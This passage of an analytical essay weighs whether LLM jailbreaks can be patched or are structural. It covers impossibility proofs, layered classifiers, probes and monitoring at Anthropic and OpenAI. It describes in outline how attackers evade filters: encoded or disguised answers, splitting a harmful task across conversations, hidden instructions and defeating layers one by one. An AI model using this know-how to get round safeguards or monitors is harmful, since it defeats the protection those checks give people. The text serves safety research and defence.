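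Even so, much of the patching view is consistent with the study's results. The 12 defences stayed fixed while under attack, and the experiment ended there, whereas in the repair cycle the developer would then update the defence. Nasr and colleagues also did not try to measure how much effort a successful attack took. They gave their automated attack on the detection systems each detector's confidence score after every attempt, which ordinary users of a hosted model would not normally see. Defences that fail under these conditions may still delay real attackers long enough for the developer to respond, and the researchers say that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

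### Whether layers answer the objection

Defenders of patching can also reply that most of these defences were academic proposals, and that the study tested each one alone while companies deploy several together. This reply is partly fair, but one of the defeated detectors, Google's Model Armor, is a commercial product, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

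How much a second layer helps depends on how often it misses the same attacks as the first. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. More generally, the share that gets past both is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each layer misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get past both, so the second layer is still worth having but helps much less than it would if the misses were unrelated.

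In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) studied how much the failures of real safeguards overlap. They protected two open-weight models with seven safeguards and attacked each safeguard separately. Safeguards with very different mechanisms tended to fail on the same harmful requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not distinguish the overlap between any pair of safeguards from the overlap between two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier than others to get any model to answer.

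In the main test, one of the seven safeguards, a classifier, reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. Another reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. A different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget got past the classifier 19% of the time. The full set of safeguards also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from testing each safeguard separately. Both models were small and dated from 2023, so these figures cannot be applied to a current commercial system. They do show that the number of safeguards is a poor guide to how much protection they provide together.

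Evidence from production systems is mixed. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both have layered safeguards, withstood every combination of known techniques that Timm and colleagues tried. But that test deliberately excluded attacks that adjust to the target's responses, the kind that defeated the defences in Nasr's study. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated, adaptive method that had produced universal jailbreaks against the strongest deployed defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers had made progress but that attackers still succeeded at a high rate. Layered safeguards seem to make known techniques much less useful, which is a large part of what patching is for, but they have not stopped attackers who adapt.

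### What would count as a successful patch

The least demanding standard is that the reported technique no longer works. A developer can check this by rerunning the original prompts. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its Fable 5 repair is this type of result. Meeting this standard matters most when a working prompt is already circulating, because many people who could not have devised such a prompt will copy it. It gives little protection against someone who understands why the prompt worked.

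A better repair blocks a whole class of techniques. To test for that, the developer needs variants that it did not use in training, preferably written by people who have access to the repaired system and are trying to defeat it. Peng and colleagues tested with variants that were not used in training, but those variants were not written by people attacking the repaired system.

On the patching view, a fix is best judged by whether it makes the next jailbreak more expensive to find. FAR.AI has estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for attackers using its own tools and random search. The cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost above $14,000. These figures compare whole systems and leave out adaptive attacks, so they cannot show the effect of a single patch. A developer could measure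 that effect by giving equally skilled teams the same budget to attack the system before and after a patch, while keeping the false positive rate constant. If the second team needed no more time or money than the first, the patch would have removed one jailbreak without making the system harder to break.

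## The view that the weakness is structural

On the structural view, developers can block any particular jailbreak, but others will always remain, because the weakness comes from what the model can do or from how it learned to do it. People who hold this view rely on three arguments. The first is that attackers and defenders need the same work from a model, so it is often impossible to tell from the text of a request which of them is asking. The second is that the skills a model learns in training carry over to a wider range of requests than its refusals do. The third is a set of mathematical proofs that certain kinds of safeguard must have gaps. Each argument applies to different requests and rests on different evidence, though people often treat them as one.

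### The same work for attackers and defenders

In June 2026, Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to fix insecure code. Katie Moussouris argued on Luta Security's site that this worked because the requests were defensive, and that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". She said the same of every capable model, including the foreign and open-weight ones that export controls cannot reach. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, agreed, pointing out that coding models exist to fix bugs and that security flaws are the most important bugs to fix.

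Anthropic disagrees with Moussouris about whether this was a bypass, but it accepts much of her premise. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the four categories its classifiers use for cyber requests: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The high-risk dual-use category includes writing exploits and penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. Anthropic writes that the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Fable 5's classifiers cannot determine either, so Anthropic intends them to block the whole category until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows are trustworthy.

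Better training would not solve this when attackers and defenders send exactly the same text. Suppose that a share q of the people who send some text x are attackers and the rest are defenders. A safeguard whose only input is x must treat them all alike. If it blocks x, it wrongly refuses a share 1 − q of the senders, and if it allows x, it wrongly helps a share q. Its error rate on x is therefore at least the smaller of q and 1 − q, however well the developer trains it. If one sender in 100 is an attacker, blocking x turns away 99 defenders for each attacker it stops. The developer has to choose which error to make, and blocking x may still be right if the attacker could do enough damage.

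Users can say in the prompt that they have permission, but an attacker can type the same sentence. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied how models respond to such statements, using 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the requests in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers rewrote such requests without the statement, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so most of the difference seems to have come from the statement. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate claims of authority with jailbreak attempts.

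Newer models may handle these claims more sensibly, but no model can verify one by reading it. Models also have trouble with the more basic task of telling who is speaking. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), when a passage's label conflicts with its writing style, models rely more on the style to identify the speaker.

Anthropic's categories are also hard to apply from the request alone. Anthropic classes fixing a simple flaw as benign, but finding a flaw that other widely available models would miss as high-risk. The user may make the same request in both cases, because the difference is in the code. A classifier that checks only the request would have to predict how hard the flaw is to find before anyone has found it. A classifier that also checks the answer has more information, but it still has to estimate whether other models could have found the flaw.

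Events since June have partly supported Moussouris's claim. Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique almost every time, so that particular behaviour was fixable, but the classifier also causes more false positives, as she predicted any fix would. Anthropic has not published the figure needed to judge whether this seriously harms defensive work.

The argument is much weaker for plainly criminal requests. Anthropic's prohibited category includes ransomware, sabotage of power and water systems, and data theft. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques on this list, such as evading detection software, but it judges that they help attackers far more. A developer loses fairly little by refusing such requests from everyone. If jailbreaks work on these requests too, there must be another explanation, and the most influential one concerns training.

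### Skills that spread further than refusals

By 2023, safety training worked well against direct requests for harmful things. In one test of 32 such requests, GPT-4 answered 3% and Claude v1.3 answered none. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why the same models complied when users asked differently.

They called the first reason competing objectives. A developer trains a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe. These aims usually agree, but a prompt can make them conflict, so that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless instruction or by producing text that would be very unusual in its training data. The aims conflict even during safety training. The method on which GPT-4's training was based rewards good answers but also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, so the model keeps some of its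 tendency to answer.

The other reason was mismatched generalisation. Models learn their skills from an enormous variety of text, but learn to refuse from a much smaller and narrower collection. A model may understand a request in an unusual form even though it resembles nothing in the model's safety training. The model then answers the request instead of refusing it.

Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design most of the 30 attacks they tested. For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack succeeded against GPT-4 and at least one against Claude v1.3. The researchers then tried the three strongest attacks on 317 requests they had not seen when designing the attacks. At least one of the three succeeded on 96% of these requests against GPT-4 and 99% against Claude. A control test also supported the explanation. One set of instructions, meant to make refusing difficult, succeeded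 on 25% of requests to GPT-4 but on none when the researchers reversed the instructions.

Wei and colleagues made two observations that weigh against the patching view. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to resist harmful role play, and the model refused every role-play attack, and even a harmless request in the same form. But other attacks succeeded on all 32 requests. The researchers also found a weakness that appeared only in the more capable of two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests written in a common text encoding, while GPT-4 understood them and complied with about a third. The researchers concluded that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves, and that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

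The evidence for the two causes was indirect, because neither company let outsiders examine how it had trained its models. Wei and colleagues also counted any answer on the requested topic as a success, without grading its quality. Later research has supported the general picture and changed some of the details. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for mismatched generalisation, using attacks that combine several techniques. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) cites more specific findings from 2024 that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer, and that a common training method taught a model to bypass harmful knowledge without removing it. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the 2023 account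 as a hypothesis, and describes the reasons for these failures as "insufficiently understood".

If safety training is shallow, deeper training might help. Wei and colleagues argued that jailbreaks may be inherent in existing methods of safety training, a weaker claim than that they are inherent in capable models. They suggested that developers might have to build in human values from the start of training to resolve the conflict between objectives. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan draw a similar distinction in a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). They regard models' overconfidence and eagerness to please as training choices, but think that resistance to prompt injection will need fundamental advances in AI science.

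The record since 2023 suggests that developers have narrowed the gap without closing it. Wei and colleagues expected combinations of simple attacks to be the hardest to defend against, because there are so many of them. Yet in the July 2026 comparison, no such combination was universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This does not show that refusal training now generalises as widely as the models' capabilities, because separate classifiers account for some of the improvement. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that stronger safeguards push attackers towards more complex jailbreaks, which is consistent with the easy gaps closing while harder ones remain. AISI had found such harder gaps in the strongest deployed defences in February 2026.

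### A proof about behaviour that training makes rare

Past jailbreaks show only that attackers have found gaps in safeguards so far. Several researchers have tried to prove that such gaps must always exist. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) gave one of the earliest proofs in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*.

They give each sentence s a score B(s) between −1, for very bad behaviour, and +1, for very good. They then treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

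P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the model's probability distribution over text, P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Safety training makes α small.

The theorem has three assumptions. The weight α is greater than zero. The bad component's average score stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. And the two components remain distinguishable: in text drawn from the bad component, each new sentence favours that component over the good one by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Then for any ε > 0, however small, there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

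(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

In the proof, a prompt serves as evidence about which component is producing the text. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt s the odds of the bad component are α/(1 − α) multiplied by P₋(s)/P₊(s). Each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies these odds by about e^β, so enough of them will make the bad component the more likely source for any starting value of α above zero.

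Rarity therefore gives little protection. With β = 5, the low end of the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated for the Llama family of models, making the bad component a thousand times rarer lengthens the sufficient prompt by only 1.4 sentences. Having the model write n answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds (log n)/β sentences. Fixed instructions to behave well help more, because the sufficient prompt length grows roughly in proportion to the length of the instructions. The theorem does not apply if α is exactly zero, which is one reason to try to keep a dangerous capability out of a model altogether.

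Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model. Its behaviour deteriorated at about the rate they predicted, and the turning point came after roughly three sentences. They estimated that β was about five times larger in this model than in the version without safety training. From this they conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

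The experiment concerned traits such as disagreeableness, and producing a disagreeable sentence is very different from producing a working exploit. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so the researchers used separately trained models as stand-ins. The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption about β. If the components become harder to tell apart as the prompt grows, the sufficient prompt length may rise much faster as α falls. The theorem covers only the model itself, not a system in which a separate classifier also reads the prompt.

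### Proofs about judging what a model writes

A developer might accept that the model will sometimes produce forbidden content and rely on a checker to catch it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no checker can do this reliably. Their argument starts from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs.

Suppose a developer permits or forbids programs according to which inputs they accept. Unless the developer's rule permits every program or forbids every program, no procedure can correctly classify all programs under it. The standard proof shows that such a procedure could also determine whether any given program will ever stop running, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible.

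Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers. The theorem also allows a checker to be right about nearly every program that people write, or to reject any program it cannot classify. Antivirus software has always worked under the same limit, and is imperfect but useful.

Their own theorem covers outputs of limited length. Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts up to n tokens long, and let A be the set of those texts that the checker allows. Suppose the model can rewrite its answer using any reversible transformation the user specifies, and the user may know how to reverse it when the checker does not. Suppose also that a forbidden text remains forbidden after it is transformed. Then A must be either empty or the whole of Σⁿ, so the checker has to forbid every text or allow every text.

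The proof is by contradiction. If the checker allowed some texts and forbade others, one could pair a group of allowed texts with an equally large group of forbidden ones. Each allowed text might then be a disguised form of its forbidden partner, so the checker would have to forbid it.

This treats every text that could be a disguise as one. In principle a bread recipe could encode an exploit, but a model is very unlikely to write such a recipe unless someone asks for a disguised answer, and a checker that reads the request may detect that. Glukhov and colleagues say this theorem does not cover systems that judge requests and answers together, as many current classifiers do.

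They also argue that a user can obtain something harmful without disguising any request. Many harmful things consist of harmless parts, just as a malicious program may consist of functions that each have ordinary uses. If w is the harmful whole, then w = S(e₁, …, eₖ), where the e's are now the parts and S is the plan for putting them together. A user can request each part in a separate conversation. A checker that sees one conversation at a time may judge every part correctly and still not prevent w.

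However, the attacker has to know the plan and which parts to ask for. In the extreme case the parts are single letters, and someone who can put those in the right order already has the text. The more harmless the parts, the more expertise the attacker has to supply. This limits how much the method helps a novice, but it may still save a skilled attacker time on the routine parts. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the matter as a computer security problem and use access controls and user monitoring as well as better checkers.

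### A proof about filters weaker than the model

Classifiers have to be fast and cheap to run, so they are usually much smaller than the model they guard. Ball and colleagues proved that this difference in computing power can make the classifier fail.

Their main theorem concerns filters that read prompts. Let G be any source of innocent prompts that produces enough variety. Then there are a source of harmful prompts G′, which runs about as fast as G, and a language model M′, such that prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output but no filter F that runs much faster than M′ can tell the two sources apart. In symbols, for every such filter,

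Pr[F blocks z, with z from G′] ≈ Pr[F blocks z, with z from G]

So a filter that lets most innocent prompts through also lets most of these harmful ones through.

The theorem assumes that the filter cannot see the model's internal workings when in use, and that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle seals a message cryptographically so that opening it takes a set amount of computation that nobody can speed up, even by using many computers at once. Most cryptographers consider their existence plausible, but nobody has proved it. In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful instruction in a prompt that looks ordinary. Uncovering the instruction takes more computation than the filter can do, but less than the model can do.

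A second theorem covers filters applied to a model's answers. For any model M, there is another model M′ whose outputs are harmful by some standard of harm, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from M's outputs, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are easy to build wherever harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem matters most for outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee. Exploits may be among the easier cases, since one can run code in isolation and see what it does.

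The theorem about prompts shows that there is some model that no weaker filter can protect. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes the result more broadly, as showing that there will always be a way through any filter. The proof builds its model specially, with a procedure for finding and obeying hidden instructions. Ball and colleagues admit that the model's behaviour is contrived, but reply that weaknesses that looked artificial in theory have often turned into real attacks. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts that thieves used in 2016 to take more than $60 million.

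Some practical evidence already supports them. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment by Jaiden Fairoze of Berkeley and colleagues, who disguised requests so that the filters on Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could not interpret them but the models behind the filters could. The disguise was far simpler than anything in the proof. Wei and colleagues had warned of this failure when they argued that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model.

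Developers can respond by giving the filter more computing power or access to the model's internal state. The theorem about prompts does not cover either response. Ball and colleagues object that a developer with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead. This seems too strong for a commercial developer, because a system trained only to recognise dangerous requests could be as capable as the main model and still be no use for writing software. The real obstacle is cost, because a filter of that size might double the computation needed for each answer.

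### How much follows from the existence of a bypass

Each of these theorems shows that a jailbreak exists, but none shows how hard it is to find. A combination lock is useful even though some combination opens it, because trying every combination takes too long. Wolf and colleagues limit the length of the prompt, but not the search needed to find it. The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length, so even a three-sentence prompt could be very hard to find. Their method relied on a second model trained to behave badly, which an attacker on a hosted service would have to build or approximate.

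The theorem in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) does not establish that every policy can be defeated by some prompt. NIST, the US standards agency, nevertheless announced it in June 2026 as a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, in *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*. The theorem, adapted from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, states that for any checker C there is a truth T such that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every proof p, meaning that the checker can never verify T. Here T is the statement that every program which outputs a certain forbidden prompt must exceed a certain length, which has no direct bearing on whether a filter would block the prompt. The theorem would apply even to a filter that blocked everything and so let no attack through. The claim that every policy can be defeated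 may still be true, but it is Vassilev's interpretation of the theorem.

Even someone who thinks jailbreaks are ordinary defects could accept all of Vassilev's practical advice. He recommends searching constantly for new attacks, making frequent updates, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim, he told NIST, is that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

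For plainly criminal requests, then, the evidence supports only a modest version of the structural claim. The theorems give good reason to doubt that a developer could ever guarantee a model against jailbreaks, and the history of safety training suggests that there will probably be some way to elicit a skill for as long as the model has it. Neither shows that eliciting the skill must be easy, and only measurement can establish whether it is.

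The claim is much stronger for requests that attackers and defenders have equal reason to make. An attacker who asks for ordinary debugging does not need a jailbreak, and even a perfectly trained classifier would still either refuse defenders or help attackers. The argument also covers some criminal projects, because a sufficiently expert attacker can divide them into ordinary tasks. A developer can reduce these errors only with information from outside the request, such as who is asking, who owns the code, or what the same user asked for the day before.

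## The view that jailbreaks should be made rare, costly and detectable

Even if some jailbreak will always exist, a developer can influence how long it takes to find, how much it unblocks and how soon somebody notices. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on this basis, aiming to detect and stop any universal jailbreak before attackers used it at scale. When it redeployed the model, Anthropic said it expected many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, and wanted to find the serious ones before criminals did. Safe makers similarly rate a safe by how many minutes it withstands a skilled burglar with good tools, and rely on an alarm to bring help within that time.

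In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top red-team experts. That would stop most amateurs, but a criminal group or an intelligence agency could easily afford several days of expert time. Whoever finds a jailbreak can also share it freely, so others don't have to repeat the work. The approach therefore depends at least as much on detecting attacks quickly as on making jailbreaks hard to find.

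Making jailbreaks harder to find also makes them easier to detect, because a longer search gives the developer more chances to notice it. If monitoring catches a share d of attempts, the chance that it misses all of n attempts is (1 − d)ⁿ. With d at 5%, a run of 50 attempts goes unnoticed about 8% of the time. Attackers can escape detection more often than this if they spread their attempts over several accounts, or if the monitoring keeps missing the same kind of attempt.

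### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic's researchers introduced the method behind its classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The developer writes a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language about what the classifier should block and allow. A language model then uses these rules to write many example requests and answers. The researchers altered the examples to make the classifier more robust and added many harmless texts to limit false positives. They then trained the classifier to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

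Anthropic used the same procedure in August 2026 to loosen Fable 5's biology safeguards, which had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses and asked internal and external experts to comment. They then generated new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still blocked harmful requests and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests that Fable 5 handed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The revision took several weeks, so a developer can block a whole subject much sooner than it can train a classifier to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

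The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked the model's answer as it appeared and could stop it partway. Together they added 23% to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of requests from real users. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would refuse 3,800 of them, most of them presumably harmless.

### Checking the answer together with the request

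Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had found two ways around this design. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through a long, otherwise harmless text so that the prompt classifier did not recognise it. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that could not compare it with the request. Because both exploited the separation between the two classifiers, the researchers replaced them with a single exchange classifier, which checks each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

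They tested this and two later designs against the older one. All of the systems were meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results may not carry over exactly to cyber misuse. Red-teamers competing for bounties looked for a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight test questions. The researchers counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Cunningham and colleagues reported these results:

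| Design | Computing cost compared with the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Share of real users' requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 28% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.009 | 0.036% |
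| Activation probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier more than halved the rate at which red-teamers found vulnerabilities. Four techniques got the model to answer all eight questions under the older design, and the red-teamers who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one technique did so under the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. But the new classifier cost 50% more to run, because a larger model had to process the answers as well as the prompts.

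### Running cheap checks first

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues had a small classifier screen every exchange and pass the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. The small classifier can afford to flag many harmless exchanges, because a flag leads to another check and not to a refusal. If the small classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the large one costs c₂, and a share f of exchanges goes on to the large one, the average cost is

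c₁ + f × c₂

In this test the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. Together they used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the large classifier on every exchange. The small classifier accounted for more than three quarters of that total, so it was the obvious place to look for further savings.

The final design replaces the small classifier with a probe, a very simple calculation on the main model's activations. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. The main model has to compute them anyway, so the probe can reuse them almost for free. At each token t, the probe calculates

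pₜ = σ(w · ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at that point, w is a list of weights learned in training, and b is a constant. The function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. For one open-weight model, the researchers estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

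With c₁ close to zero, the total compute depends almost entirely on the share of exchanges the probe passes on. On real traffic that share was about 5.5%, which reduces the total from 0.43 to about 0.055 of the compute needed to check everything with the large classifier. This matches the eightfold saving the researchers measured.

Training the probe was harder than running it. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token, before the answer is complete. Harmful exchanges often begin harmlessly, so simple training would lead the probe to flag harmless openings. To prevent this, the researchers averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger a block. They also weighted training toward the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that a low score on a harmless opening carried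 almost no penalty.

The best probe missed roughly 1.4% of the attacks in about 7,000 exchanges recorded from earlier red-teaming. This was almost as good as the large classifier, although the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The two tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. For an escalated exchange, the final design weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%.

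Anthropic ran this system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the 2025 system, but they also found that the older design's rate had already fallen to 0.073%, and that both intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one. The reduction in computing is much more impressive. If the older design still added 23% to the computing needed to run a model, the new one would add less than 1%.

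The evidence on security is encouraging but thinner. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design and found one high-risk vulnerability, which did not yield detailed answers to all eight questions. At the older design's rate, the expected number for the same number of queries would be three or four, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The questions and bounties also changed between some of the tests. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks against the design with a small and a large classifier, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

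### How Fable 5 and Opus 5 apply the design to cyber misuse

In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described how the company had adapted this design to cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a language model trained as a classifier, and the two outputs are combined to make the decision. Fable 5's safeguards work the same way. Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on prohibited exchanges altered to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then had automated red-teamers attack the classifiers and added their attacks to the training data. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because those could enable large-scale abuse.

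Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block all prohibited and high-risk dual-use requests, but treats the other two categories less strictly. Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and looking for flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects the classifiers to allow many of these requests, but they still block a large fraction as part of the safety margin. The benign category covers work such as debugging, analysing logs and reverse-engineering malware. Anthropic does not intend to block any of this work, but the classifiers also block some of it because of the safety margin.

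The margin makes jailbreaks harder because the classifier can be partly fooled and still block the request. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1, and an attacker's disguise lowers the score of a plainly harmful request from 0.9 to 0.5. If the classifier blocks everything above 0.6, the disguised request gets through. If it blocks everything above 0.3, the attacker needs a much better disguise, and a weaker one will only work on requests that were nearly harmless already. But the lower threshold also blocks every legitimate request that scores between 0.3 and 0.6.

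Anthropic has since adjusted the margin from model to model. Opus 5 lets anyone search source code for flaws, but still blocks searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. Attackers often have only the compiled version, while defenders usually have the source. Claude Fable 5.1 follows the same rule, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in September. Fable 5.1 has a wider margin than Opus 5 because it is better at cyber tasks, but Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Varying the margin this way is reasonable because a missed request does more damage when the underlying model is stronger.

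### What happens after a block

In early data, Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. Because an honest user who triggers the classifier by mistake still gets a useful answer, Anthropic can set the classifier to block more borderline requests than it could if every block were a refusal.

On long tasks, the switch may come late. Anthropic ran 410 attempts at a test in which models write exploits for a browser component, allowing up to 300 steps per attempt. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of the attempts, but after an average of 27 steps. The test didn't include any efforts to evade the classifiers, as a real attack would.

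The choice of fallback model also matters because it determines how much help a blocked attacker still receives. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Fable 5.1's cyber requests even though the newer Opus 5 had become the fallback for biology. This seems wise, since with safeguards switched off, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits in the browser test and Opus 4.8 produced two.

Anthropic keeps all business customers' traffic with Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. It uses the data to catch attackers who split a harmful project across several conversations, and to identify false positives. Anthropic says it logs every time staff view the data, does not train models on it, and deletes it after the 30 days in almost all cases.

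Retention gives Anthropic records to search, but someone still has to recognise the pattern. An attacker who works slowly enough may leave only a fragment of the project in any 30-day period.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI uses a similar design. Its GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, consists of Sol, Terra and Luna, in descending order of ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists refusal training, classifiers that can stop an answer partway through, and automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a fast classifier scans every conversation for material related to biological, chemical or cyber attacks. On Sol and Terra, another classifier monitors the model's activations and can pause an answer until a separate reasoning model has checked it.

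If a user's behaviour looks suspicious, OpenAI's systems may review that user's other conversations, and staff may then suspend or ban the account. Cyber Security News reports that this review is meant to distinguish persistent attackers from legitimate security researchers. Repeated behaviour is better evidence of intent than a single request. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked request on a less capable model, whereas Anthropic switches them to one automatically.

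OpenAI reports that Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models. It does not report how much of the blocked activity was harmful, so the increase could reflect better detection, more blocking of borderline activity, or both. OpenAI acknowledges that its more conservative approach causes friction for harmless users.

The improvement seems to have come from the layers around the model. When OpenAI tested Sol without them, Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. To find weaknesses in the whole system, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. It continues the search after release, and reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks.

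OpenAI also places safeguards at several points along the way to serious harm. A cyberattack usually takes a series of successful steps, and OpenAI intends to stop an attacker at one step even if the model has helped with another. This makes a narrow jailbreak much less useful, but a universal jailbreak could unblock every step at once.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it was the most capable model the company had broadly deployed (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI still describes its general approach as trained refusals, classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of attackers. The standard version declines some routine defensive work. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it will not write proof-of-concept exploits, and that OpenAI initially limited access for advanced security work to a small group.

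### How much protection the layers add together

Suppose a system has three layers, such as refusal training, a classifier and monitoring, and each misses 10% of attacks. That rate is realistic for refusal training, since Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests. If the layers fail independently, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

As with two layers, this calculation is too hopeful if a single technique can defeat several of them at once. Suppose that 2% of attacks use a technique that all three layers miss. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so it must miss about 8.2% of the others. If those other misses are independent, the share that gets past all three layers is

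0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 2.05%

That is about 20 times the original estimate, even though each layer performs as well as before when tested alone. Almost all successful attacks use the shared technique. Real attackers also won't choose their techniques at random. Once they know of one that defeats every layer, they will use it every time, so the average success rate over all attacks will be a poor estimate of their chances.

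Attackers may also be able to defeat the layers one at a time. If every attempt has to get past all three by luck, an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts on average. If the attacker can tell which layer stopped each attempt, and can keep what worked against the others, about 10 attempts per layer may be enough, or 30 in total.

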